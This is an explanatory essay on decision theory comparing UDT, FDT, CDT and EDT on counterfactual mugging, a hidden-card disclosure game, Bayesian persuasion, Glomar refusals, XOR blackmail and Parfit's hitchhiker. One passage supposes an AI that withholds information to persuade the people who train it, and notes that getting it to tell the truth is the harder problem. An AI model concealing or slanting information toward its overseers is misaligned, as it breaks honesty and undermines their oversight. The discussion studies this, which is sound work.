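Pay: 1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse: 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $100 = $100

*What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) notes that UDT pays. UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 agree here because the program calls S with only one input. FDT as published also pays.

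TDT and UDT agree here that the agent's output determines the forecast, and a TDT agent that had not yet heard the result would also compare $5,050 with $100. They disagree only about whether hearing the result should change the calculation.

Yudkowsky saw this difficulty in July 2009, shortly before Dai proposed UDT. He thought paying was the only answer a self-modifying agent could consistently endorse, but he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know how the coin had fallen, but he could not formally specify which knowledge it should set aside. LessWrong's wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* (2023) describes TDT's answer as seemingly undefined. A TDT agent will pay if the tails outcome still counts towards its utility in the graph it uses, but the theory does not require such a graph.

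An updating agent may also pay if it suspects that it is a simulation. For example, the predictor might make its forecast by running the agent, only after tails, and telling the simulated agent that the coin fell heads. An agent that hears "heads" then can't tell whether it is real and has lost or is the simulation and the coin fell tails, and each possibility has probability 1/2. If it cares about the real balance, even a CDT agent finds that paying is worth $5,050, much as Neal's version of CDT takes one box when it might be a simulation. Soares and Fallenstein remark, about a related problem, that an agent choosing policies acts, in a sense, as though it could not tell a real observation from somebody's prediction. But UDT pays even if the predictor only analysed the agent's code and the agent knows that it is real and has lost. From here on, we assume that it knows this.

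### The case for refusing

The agent can keep its $100, and paying brings it nothing. A policy of paying could have gained it money only if the coin had fallen tails, and the agent knows that it did not. Someone who refuses can accept that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had fallen tails, so repeating this point gives the agent no new reason to pay.

Nesov saw why this is compelling, and he ruled out several easy replies. The predictor will never make the agent another offer, so paying can't earn anything later. The agent also can't count on a version of itself collecting the $10,000 in another branch of the universe. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a random event can turn out differently in different branches, but Nesov stipulates that this coin falls the same way in almost all of them.

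In Dai's theory, the agent should care about the tails outcome because it still counts in the agent's utility function, even after the coin lands heads. Dai suggests that a general decision theory should by default allow for the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists. An agent that still cares about the tails outcome has a reason to pay. But that preference is unusual, and this answer doesn't explain why an agent that cares only about what actually happens should pay.

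Readers of Nesov's post looked for everyday cases in which paying seems natural. In one, a lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people who replied thought they owed Bob his $100, because the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it and they judged his purchase by what he knew then. Other readers objected that Bob is a friend whose future favours are worth encouraging. The example also doesn't specify that Bob would have handed over a winning ticket only if he expected you to repay him for a losing one. It therefore supports reimbursing friends more than it supports paying a predictor you will never meet again.

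The LessWrong entry describes a symmetric version of the bet, which Chris Leong and a forum member called cousin_it proposed independently. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls. It pays $10,000 if it judges that the agent would also have paid had the coin fallen the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 however the coin falls, and one that always refuses gains nothing. After heads, a CDT agent reasons that the $10,000 depends on what it would have done after tails, so it keeps its $100 and gets no prize.

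This shows that what an agent would have done in other circumstances can cost it real money. It is weaker evidence that the agent should stop updating. An EDT or TDT agent that expects to treat the two requests alike would also pay, because it can infer from its output on heads what it would have returned on tails. The agent that pays in the symmetric version also collects the prize, whereas in Nesov's version the whole benefit goes to a version of the agent that never existed. The LessWrong entry calls cases like Nesov's "mixed-upside" to distinguish them from ones like Newcomb's problem, in which the agent itself gains.

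Nesov's readers also objected that, even if the agent should judge policies by its prior, the expected-value calculation leaves out other predictors it might meet. Suppose that with probability p the agent meets a predictor that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the original one, and otherwise it meets the original. A policy of paying gains (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing gains p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updating agent could ignore the second predictor after meeting the original, but a UDT agent can't, because it judges its policy by the probabilities it assigned before meeting either. UDT therefore recommends paying only if the prior makes predictors who reward payers sufficiently more likely than those who reward refusers.

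### Is a certain loss always irrational?

The case for refusing to pay relies on a principle few people would question, that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should not take the worse one. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay defending FDT, argues that this principle conflicts with two others that seem equally plausible, so every theory has to give up one of the three.

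One of the rival principles, from the philosopher Jack Spencer, is that an agent should not settle for a fixed outcome if another option would leave it free to choose something better. In Spencer's example, the agent chooses one of three boxes. Box 3 always holds $40. If the predictor expects the agent to take Box 3, it puts $50 in each of the other two. Otherwise it puts $100 in whichever of Boxes 1 and 2 it expects the agent to leave, and nothing in the one it expects the agent to take. Boxes 1 and 2 always hold $100 between them, so a CDT agent expects at least $50 from one of them and never takes Box 3. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent averages about $1.

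Suppose the agent can either enter this game or take a guaranteed $5, and the predictor makes its forecast only after the agent enters. A CDT agent that knows how it would play takes the $5, even though it could have entered and received $40.

EDT violates the remaining principle, which says that an agent should prefer B to A if B would be at least as good however some fact turned out, and better in at least one case, and the choice has no effect on that fact. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would take both boxes if it knew their contents, whatever they were, but it takes only the opaque box when it does not know. If the predictor is perfect, the agent would pay up to $998,999 to avoid being told what the opaque box holds.

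If the essay is right, UDT can't be refuted just by showing that a UDT agent knowingly takes the worse outcome, because CDT and EDT agents also do things that look plainly irrational. But one can give up the principle and still refuse to pay. The essay leaves room for Gauthier's view, on which it is rational to drop a commitment if keeping it would leave one worse off than never having made it. After heads, a payer has $0 and an agent that never committed itself has $100, so refusing appears to be rational on Gauthier's view.

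### Precommitment and self-modification

According to the LessWrong entry, people generally agree that an agent should commit itself to paying if it can, and disagree only about an agent that did not. Nesov suggests that an agent that hears of the bet before the toss could sign a contract with a third party, under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay. After heads, it would have $0 if it paid and −$900 if it refused, so even a CDT agent would pay. With a perfect predictor, such a contract raises the agent's expected balance by $4,950.

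Defenders of paying ask why the contract should matter so much, since the predictor responds to what the agent would do, whatever the reason. An agent that pays without a contract gets the same $10,000 after tails, even if it had never heard of the bet beforehand. Someone who refuses will answer that a contract changes what happens after heads, and that wishing one had signed it changes nothing. Suppose an insurer tells a homeowner, after a year without a fire, that it would have covered her house if it had judged that she would now pay the premium. Most people would say that she owes nothing. Yet if insurers could reliably judge who would pay, homeowners who refused such requests would have no cover when their houses burned down.

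In the argument from self-modification, the agent changes its own code instead of relying on a contract. Yudkowsky argues that an agent which expects to meet many such problems will rewrite itself into one that pays. Soares and Fallenstein show that, for a CDT agent, this depends on timing. A CDT agent that expects to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself will rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, but once the copy exists, neither of them sees a reason to change.

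The same reasoning applies to the coin toss. Suppose the predictor examines the agent's code on Monday, allowing for any changes the agent will later make, and tosses the coin on Wednesday. On Sunday, a CDT agent expects to end up with $5,050 on average if it is a payer and $100 if it isn't, so it rewrites itself to pay. By Tuesday it regards the forecast as fixed. Becoming a payer would then cost it $100 half the time and gain it nothing, so it would spend up to $50 to avoid the change. EDT and TDT agents still favour the change on Tuesday, because they treat the forecast as varying with their decision. They stop favouring it when they learn that the coin landed heads.

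| | Before the examination | After the examination, before the toss | After learning of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| TDT | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| UDT | Pay | Pay | Pay |

So CDT, EDT and TDT all recommend, at some point before the toss, that the agent stop following them, which is awkward for a theory of rational choice. But this gives an agent no reason to pay if it learns about the bet and that it has lost at the same moment, because that agent is already in the last column.

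Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defines dynamic consistency as the principle that a plan is rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out. The updating theories CDT, EDT and TDT violate this principle because they endorse planning to pay after heads but not paying. This is so even for an agent that knows it will update properly and choose rationally at every step. UDT satisfies the principle by judging each step by the plan it belongs to. A defender of updating can reject the principle on the ground that the agent carrying out the plan knows something the planner did not.

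Game theorists face a similar problem with threats and promises. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that decision theory overlaps with game theory whenever a predictor forecasts what an agent would do in circumstances that may not arise, and that this explains why theories such as UDT can look irrational in one branch of a problem. Paying after heads nevertheless fails a standard test in game theory, subgame perfection. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this test, which requires every move in a strategy to be the best available when the player makes it. It fits games in which players respond only to one another's moves, but this predictor responds to the agent's strategy itself.

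### Designing an agent and advising one

Part of the dispute may come from people answering different questions. A designer asks which decision procedure would give an agent the best average results across everything that could happen to it. An adviser asks which option would best serve an agent that already has certain beliefs and options. In Dai's example, the designer considers both outcomes of the coin toss, while the adviser considers only what the AI should do once the coin has landed heads.

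The case for paying is very strong from the designer's point of view. A programmer who writes S before the predictor examines it, and who will get whatever money the AI receives, should write a program that pays. This is true under CDT as well. In a comment below Dai's post, a reader derives a rule for the AI from this. The AI imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to list the best output for every possible input, then returns the entry for the input it received. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

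The designer must supply a prior, which the adviser does not need. The choice matters because a programmer who already knew that the coin had landed heads would write a program that refuses to pay.

One could use UDT as the theory for designers and CDT or EDT as the theory for advisers. The objection is that an agent's choices at different times are supposed to serve the same ends. An adviser who recommends refusing to pay after heads would have told the same agent, before the toss, to spend thousands of dollars on a contract that stops it from refusing. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* similarly argues that because a person's earlier and later selves are the same person, the later self's view should not win automatically, and that giving priority to the earlier self leaves the person better off in general. The adviser can reply that the later self knows more, because it has seen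 how the coin landed.

### Reading the theories as theories of commitment

Another proposal keeps the advice of UDT and FDT but gives up the claim that they describe rational choice. It takes them to describe which commitments it would have been best to make, while CDT or EDT can still determine which act is rational apart from any commitment. Someone could make a general commitment today to do whatever it would have been best to commit to in advance. If she later lost the predictor's bet, she would pay, and she would not have to believe that her choice affects anything unreal. She could even consider the payment irrational and make it anyway, as people get up early because they resolved to the night before.

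This makes paying easier to understand, and it works well for bets the person has not yet heard about. It does not help an agent that learns of its loss before making any commitment, which is the case Nesov specified. To cover that case, the general commitment would have to include bets already lost, and an agent that knows about one such bet has good reason to make an exception for it.

### What would settle the dispute

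Running the experiment would not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect the same results. If 1,000 agents that pay and 1,000 that refuse faced a perfect predictor, about 500 of the payers would end up with nothing and about 500 with $10,100, while every refuser would have $100. Defenders of paying compare the averages of the two groups, while defenders of refusing compare only the agents that saw heads, among whom the refusers are $100 richer.

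The designer's argument for paying would fail if an updating agent did better on average under a prior that the designer had good reason to use. This can't happen with a fixed prior and unlimited computing power, so an objection would have to concern the choice of prior or the computing power needed to search for a policy.

Defenders of refusing ask how paying benefits the agent in its actual situation. They could accept that it should pay if it might be the predictor's simulation, if the same bet would be repeated, or if it cared about what would have happened had the coin landed tails. Otherwise, they would need an argument that an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that was worth having. Defenders of paying tend to assume this, but the adviser is asking whether it is true.

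## Lowering another agent's estimate: the high and low card game

Readers may suspect a trick in counterfactual mugging because it involves a predictor that tosses coins and offers strange bargains. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant devised a card game that poses the same choice with an ordinary opponent. Player A draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to player B. B then states a probability p that the card is high. A loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so A wants B's estimate to be as low as possible.

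B does best by being honest. B loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. If B believes that the card is high with probability q, B's expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p = q. The two play only once and make no side deals. They sit in separate rooms, so B can't read A's face, but B is very good at working out how A reasons. A can show the card or keep it hidden, but can't fake one.

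A policy of showing low cards leads to large losses for A, even though showing the card seems obviously right when A holds a low one. Showing it lowers B's estimate to 0, so A loses nothing, whereas A may lose something by hiding it.

### What each policy costs

Without randomising, A has four possible policies. If B correctly works out which one A follows, A's losses are:

| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
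|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only high cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

If A shows only low cards, B knows that a hidden card is high. If A shows only high cards, B knows that a hidden card is low. B's estimate stays at the prior of 1/2 only if A never shows a card.

A might hope to do better by showing low cards some of the time. Suppose A never shows a high card and shows a low one with probability r. The card then stays hidden with probability 1/2 + (1 − r)/2 = (2 − r)/2. High cards account for 1/2 of that, so B's estimate on seeing no card is

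p = (1/2) ÷ ((2 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

A loses nothing when it shows a card, so its average loss is

(2 − r)/2 × 1/(2 − r)² = 1/(2(2 − r))

This is $0.25 at r = 0, about $0.33 at r = 1/2 and $0.50 at r = 1. Showing low cards more often lets A avoid a loss more often, but it also makes a hidden card more likely to be high, and this second effect is always larger.

### Why a signal cannot lower the average estimate

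If B knows A's policy and updates correctly, B's estimates must average 1/2 under every policy, so A can lower B's estimate in some cases only by raising it in others. In the example with r = 1/2, B sees a low card a quarter of the time and says 0. The other three quarters of the time B says 2/3, so the average is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

A signal can therefore only spread B's estimates around 1/2, and squared loss penalises spread. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

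average loss = 1/4 + variance of B's estimate

Never showing the card makes the variance of B's estimate zero. Showing only low cards makes B estimate 0 and 1 equally often, which raises the variance to 1/4 and doubles the loss.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if a straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Squaring is convex. For example, at p = 1/2 the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has height 1/2, while the curve has height 1/4. The line shows the average loss from a signal, and the curve shows the loss from silence.

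Never showing the card is the better policy even when high and low cards are not equally likely. If a card is high with probability μ, showing only low cards costs μ dollars on average, and never showing costs μ² dollars. When one card in a hundred is high, the average losses are 1 cent and 0.01 cents.

The shape of A's loss matters much more. Suppose that A loses the square root of p instead of its square. A still wants B's estimate to be low, but the graph now bends the other way:

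Never show: √0.5 ≈ $0.71

Show only low cards: 1/2 × √0 + 1/2 × √1 = $0.50

With square-root loss, A should show its low cards, because bringing B's estimate from 1/2 down to 0 saves 71 cents, while letting it rise from 1/2 to 1 costs only another 29. With squared loss, the saving is 25 cents and the extra cost is 75, so A should hide them. If A lost p dollars, every policy would cost 50 cents on average. So wanting a low estimate isn't by itself a reason to reveal or to conceal.

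### Bayesian persuasion

Economists study the same problem under the name Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a sender who chooses in advance what information a receiver will get, and a receiver who knows about this choice and updates correctly. They prove that the sender can produce any distribution of beliefs whose average is the prior, and no other. The sender should disclose nothing if its payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief (the graph bends downwards), and everything if the function is convex. This result covers both versions of the card game, because A's payoff is minus its loss, which is concave for squared loss and convex for square-root loss.

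Many payoffs are neither. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches 50%. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfectly informative one the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, and half of those are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold. The judge convicts all of them, despite knowing that 70% of defendants are innocent.

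If A's loss depends on a threshold, its best policy can require it to reveal a high card even when hiding the card would cost nothing. Suppose A loses $1 if B's estimate is above 0.4 and nothing otherwise. A then loses $1 every time if it never shows its card, and 50 cents on average if it shows only low cards. A does best by hiding every low card and showing a third of its high ones. High cards then make up 1/3 ÷ 5/6 = 0.4 of the cards A hides, so B's estimate for a hidden card is not above the threshold. A loses $1 only when it shows a high card, which happens one time in six. No policy can do better, because B's estimates have to average 1/2, and they would average less than that if more than five sixths of them were 0.4 or less.

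A LessWrong post by an economist, also called *Bayesian persuasion*, suggested using the result to study how people can learn from an AI that might try to persuade them. The shape of the AI's payoff would then predict how much it reveals. A reply pointed out that the people who train an AI also choose its reward, so they could penalise it for withholding information. The harder problem is getting it to tell the truth, but the model assumes that the AI doesn't lie, just as Garrabrant's game assumes that A can't show a false card.

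### What A does after seeing a low card

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't conceal or distort a result once it is known. Their prosecutor, for instance, must report the investigation's full outcome. A, however, sees the card first and then decides whether to show it.

If A follows CDT and holds a low card, it treats the estimate B would give for a hidden card as already fixed at some value s. Hiding the card costs s² dollars and showing it costs nothing, so A shows it unless s is 0. EDT and TDT agents expect B to estimate 1/2 if they hide the card, but they too have updated on its being low, so they show it to avoid losing 25 cents. B can foresee this, so when any of these agents holds a high card, B estimates 1 and the agent loses $1, whether or not it shows the card.

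This is the simplest case of what economists call unravelling. Unravelling takes several steps if the cards are numbered 1 to 10 and A wants B to guess a low number. If nobody showed a card, B would guess the average, 5.5, so holders of 1 to 5 would show theirs. The hidden cards would then average 8, so holders of 6 and 7 would show theirs too, and so on until only the 10 stayed hidden. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces this result to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. It also shows that some disclosure games have equilibria in which the sender reveals only part of the information, or none.

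UDT keeps both cards in the calculation. Suppose the agent would hide a high card. On seeing a low one, it compares

Show: 1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × $1 = $0.50

Hide: 1/2 × $0.25 + 1/2 × $0.25 = $0.25

and hides it. Strictly, an agent that considers one output at a time could get stuck at always showing, because changing what it does with either card alone still leaves an average loss of 50 cents. UDT1.1 avoids this by comparing whole policies.

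Garrabrant and Abram Demski retell the game with players called Alice and Bob in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. They observe that Alice would want to commit visibly, before the deal, to keeping her card hidden. A UDT agent acts as if it had made that commitment, so it can keep a secret that an updating agent would give away. They call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. An agent dealt a low card gives up 25 cents so that it would have lost 75 cents less with a high one.

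Garrabrant prefers this version because A creates the strange bargain itself, by wanting to keep a secret, instead of having someone set out to offer it. The game also weakens one objection to paying in counterfactual mugging, that the agent might just as easily meet a predictor who rewards people for refusing. B responds as it does because it wants to be accurate. If A never shows its card and B punishes this by always saying 1, B loses 50 cents on average instead of 25.

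The main objection applies just as strongly to this game. A can see that its card is low, will never play again, and loses 25 cents for the sake of a high card it didn't draw. Poker players have a more ordinary reason to hide both weak and strong hands, since they will play more hands against people who remember. The theories disagree here only because A plays once. If A were going to play many rounds and B learned each card afterwards, even a CDT agent could have reason to hide a low card now, so that B couldn't infer later that a hidden card was high.

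Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. This is easy with two cards, but in real life an agent may face a question whose answer it had never thought of keeping secret.

People don't always use the power to commit when they have it. In an experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), reported in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, participants publicly chose a plan for reporting a hidden state, then could privately revise it after learning the state. The original plan still determined the message with a probability that the experimenters varied. When participants could withhold information but not misreport it, they planned to reveal less than they chose to reveal after learning the state, as theory predicts, and they conveyed less information when the original plan was more binding. But some participants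 planned as though they had no power to commit. Fréchette and his co-authors call them "commitment blind". In the card game, such a player would plan to show low cards even with a reliable way to promise not to.

### How well B has to understand A

The argument for hiding low cards assumes that B understands what A's silence means. Suppose instead that B draws the right inference from silence with probability w, and otherwise ignores it and says 1/2. Never showing still costs 25 cents, because 1/2 is then the right answer. If A shows only low cards, its average loss is

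1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × [w × $1 + (1 − w) × $0.25] = (1 + 3w)/8 dollars

This is less than 25 cents when w is below 1/3. If B never draws the inference, A loses only 12.5 cents on average. B's estimates then average 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the argument from Jensen's inequality no longer applies.

Randomising can now help too. If A shows a low card with probability r, and B either makes the correct inference for that r or says 1/2, the average loss is

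w/(2(2 − r)) + (1 − w)(2 − r)/8

A should always show low cards when w is 1/5 or less, never show them when w is 1/2 or more, and show them some of the time when w is between those values. At w = 1/3, always showing low cards and never showing them each cost 25 cents, while showing about 59% of them costs 23.6 cents.

Some evidence suggests that people underreact to silence. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which receivers were not sceptical enough when senders provided no information, and senders responded by disclosing less than the theory predicts. So against an ordinary person, A may benefit from showing its low cards. An opponent who has read A's code is much more likely to draw the right inference from A's silence.

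B can also be too suspicious. Suppose B recognises A's policy with probability c, but otherwise assumes that A shows low cards, as players usually do. Never showing then costs A c × $0.25 + (1 − c) × $1 on average, while showing only low cards still costs 50 cents, so never showing is better only when c is above 2/3. A player with a policy of secrecy therefore needs others to know about it. If they don't, A loses money by hiding its low cards, because B still treats every hidden card as high.

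### Refusing to confirm or deny

Governments face this problem when somebody asks whether a secret record exists. An ordinary refusal protects the record's contents but reveals that the record exists. An agency can instead give a "Glomar response", in which it neither confirms nor denies that it has any relevant records. The US Office of Government Information Services, or OGIS (2024), traces this response to a 1975 request to the Central Intelligence Agency about its operation using a recovery ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer.

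Refusing to confirm or deny works only if an agency also does it when there is nothing to hide. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, allows public authorities to give this response whether or not they hold the information. The guidance quotes a tribunal's reasoning that if only authorities holding information could refuse, a refusal would amount to an admission. Another tribunal pointed out that if an authority denies holding information in one case, a later requester who gets no denial can infer that the authority holds what they asked for.

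In one of the regulator's cases, the Greater London Authority refused to say whether the Mayor of London had an official car. It cited a consistent policy and the risk that an answer would help somebody planning an attack, and the regulator upheld the refusal. The ICO's *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny* warns that if an authority refuses only when it holds the information, people will eventually notice the pattern.

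The US Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. DOJ* (2025) reports that a US court held that agencies need not even search for records before giving a Glomar response. An agency that hasn't searched is like a player who decides whether to show the card before looking at it. The player hasn't seen a low card that it would be tempted to show, so even an updating agent would see the value of refusing.

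Individuals can adopt the same policy. The *Glomarization FAQ* (2023) describes how one anonymous person, who wants to keep secrets without lying, tries to refuse any question to which some possible answer would be worth concealing if it were true. If someone who had committed one minor crime truthfully denied every other crime the police asked about, refusing to answer only the question about that crime would give it away. The person posted the policy publicly so that people who were later refused an answer could see that it wasn't an excuse invented on the spot. In the card game, announcing the policy in this way would raise c.

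Taken literally, the policy would rule out answering "What did you do today?", since one possible answer is "I stole your car". The writer therefore weighs the harm of revealing a guilty answer against the benefit of giving an innocent one, and considers refusing to answer at random. For somebody who robs banks on 1% of days, the FAQ suggests refusing 2% of the time, or 10% for extra safety.

The squared-loss formula shows how this compromise works. Let f be the share of days on which the person refuses, including every robbery day. After a refusal, a well-informed listener gives robbery a probability of 0.01/f. If each refusal also costs the person 1 cent in goodwill, the average daily loss in dollars is

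f × (0.01/f)² + 0.01 × f = 0.0001/f + 0.01f

Refusing only on robbery days costs 1.01 cents, and so does refusing every day. Refusing on 2% of days costs 0.52 cents, and refusing on 10% of days costs the least, at 0.2 cents. These figures depend on the assumed cost of a refusal, but they show why someone who values secrecy might still answer most questions.

Garrabrant offers his game as a reply to anyone who thinks that people refuse to confirm or deny only when they have an important secret. He is right that people can refuse for other reasons, but a stranger's refusal may still be strong evidence of a secret. Suppose half of all people have something to hide and would refuse to answer. If one in ten of the others also refuses on principle, the chance that someone who refuses is hiding something is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. If half of the others refuse, the chance is still 67%. It falls to the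 prior of 50% only if everyone with nothing to hide also refuses, or if the listener knows that this particular person always refuses.

Real refusals are also weaker evidence for updateless reasoning than they seem. Governments answer many requests, and the FAQ's writer expects to face other awkward questions later, so both have ordinary reasons to be consistent. The writer mentions cooperation with hypothetical versions of oneself but doesn't think the argument needs it. In a note added in 2024, the writer admits to sometimes telling the truth in the heat of the moment, and calls following through the most important part of the policy.

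## Making one's own situation less likely: the blackmail letter and the hitchhiker

In counterfactual mugging and the card game, the agent has an even chance of facing its awkward choice whatever its policy is. But a predictor can also forecast what an agent would do in a situation and use that forecast to decide whether to put the agent there. The agent's policy then affects both how likely the situation is and how it turns out.

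Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites. The rumour has a 1% chance of being true, and an infestation would cost her $10,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if a letter asked her for $100. Paying would do nothing about termites. The predictor sends the letter if she has termites or would pay, but not both, and the letter explains this rule.

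This problem is called XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", which in logic means that exactly one of two statements is true. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an AI trades on the stock market and a researcher has its source code. The AI learns from the researcher's message that either it will pay $100 million or a scandal is coming, but not both.

If the homeowner's policy is to pay and the predictor never errs, she receives the letter whenever her house is free of termites, which is 99% of the time. If her policy is to refuse, she receives it only when she has them. Her expected losses are

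Pay: 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199

Refuse: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $100

The chance of termites is 1% whether or not the agent would pay. An agent that would pay gets the letter only when the house has no termites, while one that would refuse gets it only when the house has them. A policy of paying therefore loses $99 on average and changes only when the letter arrives.

### How each theory answers the letter

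An EDT agent holding the letter reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $100, and that if she refuses, she has them and loses $10,000, so she pays. Knowing her own desires can keep an EDT agent from choosing wrongly in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-knowledge doesn't help here, because she pays even if she knows herself perfectly and is already sure that she will pay.

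A CDT agent assigns some probability t to having termites, which her act can't change. Her expected cost is $10,000t + $100 if she pays and $10,000t if she refuses, so she refuses. A UDT agent also refuses, because a policy of paying has an expected cost of $199 and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $100.

The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares regard the case as fatal to EDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), they work out FDT's answer by holding the probability of termites fixed while varying the output of the decision procedure. Their equation counts the payment among a payer's losses in every case, even when no letter comes. With the figures above, that would make her loss $200 instead of $199, which doesn't affect the verdict.

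However, an EDT agent who chose a policy before any letter arrived would also refuse, because her policy would not be evidence about termites and she would compare the same $199 and $100. The case therefore counts only against evidential theories that update on the letter. Refusing loses less overall even though, among people who get letters, payers lose $100 each and refusers lose $10,000. Of 1,000 payers, 990 get letters, while only 10 of 1,000 refusers do. In total, the payers lose $199,000 and the refusers lose $100,000.

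CDT gives the better answer here, but its method fails in other cases. A CDT agent who refuses believes that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still had termites, so she is imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. Levinstein and Soares describe cases in which this reasoning leads to worse results. In one, taken from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for her there. Survival is worth $1,000 to her. For $1 she can buy a coin whose tosses even Death can't predict and use it to choose the city, which gives her an even chance of surviving, worth $499 after the price of the coin. Without the coin she is certain to die. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she thinks at least one of the cities must offer her an even chance or better,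 worth $500 or more, and she doesn't buy the coin.

In another case, she can also climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which makes the trip worth $500 on balance. If Death is waiting elsewhere, she survives but ends up $1 worse off than if she had died in a city. CDT ranks either city above the mountain wherever Death is. So the CDT agent goes to a city, dies and gets nothing, while an FDT agent climbs and gets $500. Schwarz is not persuaded by such examples, and writes that he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong.

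### Parfit's hitchhiker

The homeowner does better with a policy that makes the letter rarer, but a better policy can also make the agent's situation more common, as in a hitchhiker problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers it a lift in return for $1,000, which it must withdraw from a cash machine in the city. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once it arrives safely, the agent must decide whether to pay.

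CDT and EDT agents don't pay. They are already in the city, and paying would only make them $1,000 poorer. An agent that knows this about itself can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves it behind. A UDT agent compares the policies from before the driver makes her decision:

Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Don't pay: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

and pays. The driver doesn't have to be nearly so perceptive. If she is equally good at judging payers and non-payers, paying is the better policy once her accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

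Both problems fit the earlier sum for the prior expected utility of a policy π, except that the chance of each situation s now depends on the policy:

Σ P(s | π) × V(s, π)

where V(s, π) is the average utility in s, and the sum covers every situation, including those in which the agent has nothing to decide. For the letter and the lift, the terms are:

| Policy | Chance of getting the letter or lift | Loss if it comes | Loss if it doesn't | Average loss |
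|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the letter writer | 99% | $100 | $10,000 | $199 |
| Refuse the letter writer | 1% | $10,000 | $0 | $100 |
| Pay the driver | 99% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Don't pay the driver | 1% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

An agent that updates on being in a situation treats the probability of that situation as fixed, even when that probability depended on its policy. It therefore compares outcomes only in the column for that situation. An EDT agent holding the letter would rather lose $100 than $10,000, so it pays. In the city it would rather lose nothing than $1,000, so it doesn't pay. In both cases it picks the policy with the worse average outcome. CDT avoids this in the letter case because it also holds the chance of termites fixed, and so doesn't link refusing to a $10,000 loss.

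Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hitchhiker's choice is the same as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In both, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects it to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet many philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to presentation, since death in the desert is vivid and cheating one's rescuer feels like a betrayal. This explanation weakens the hitchhiker as evidence for updateless theories, because someone who follows CDT can also pay out of gratitude or because she cares about keeping her promise.

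### Refusing a blackmailer

The homeowner gains nothing merely from receiving fewer letters, but an agent facing ordinary blackmail benefits from preventing the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who has a secret that incriminates both her and the agent. She can start a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

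CDT and EDT agents pay the blackmailer, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, so she blackmails them. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability e. A payer always loses $1,000, and a refuser loses e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110 on average.

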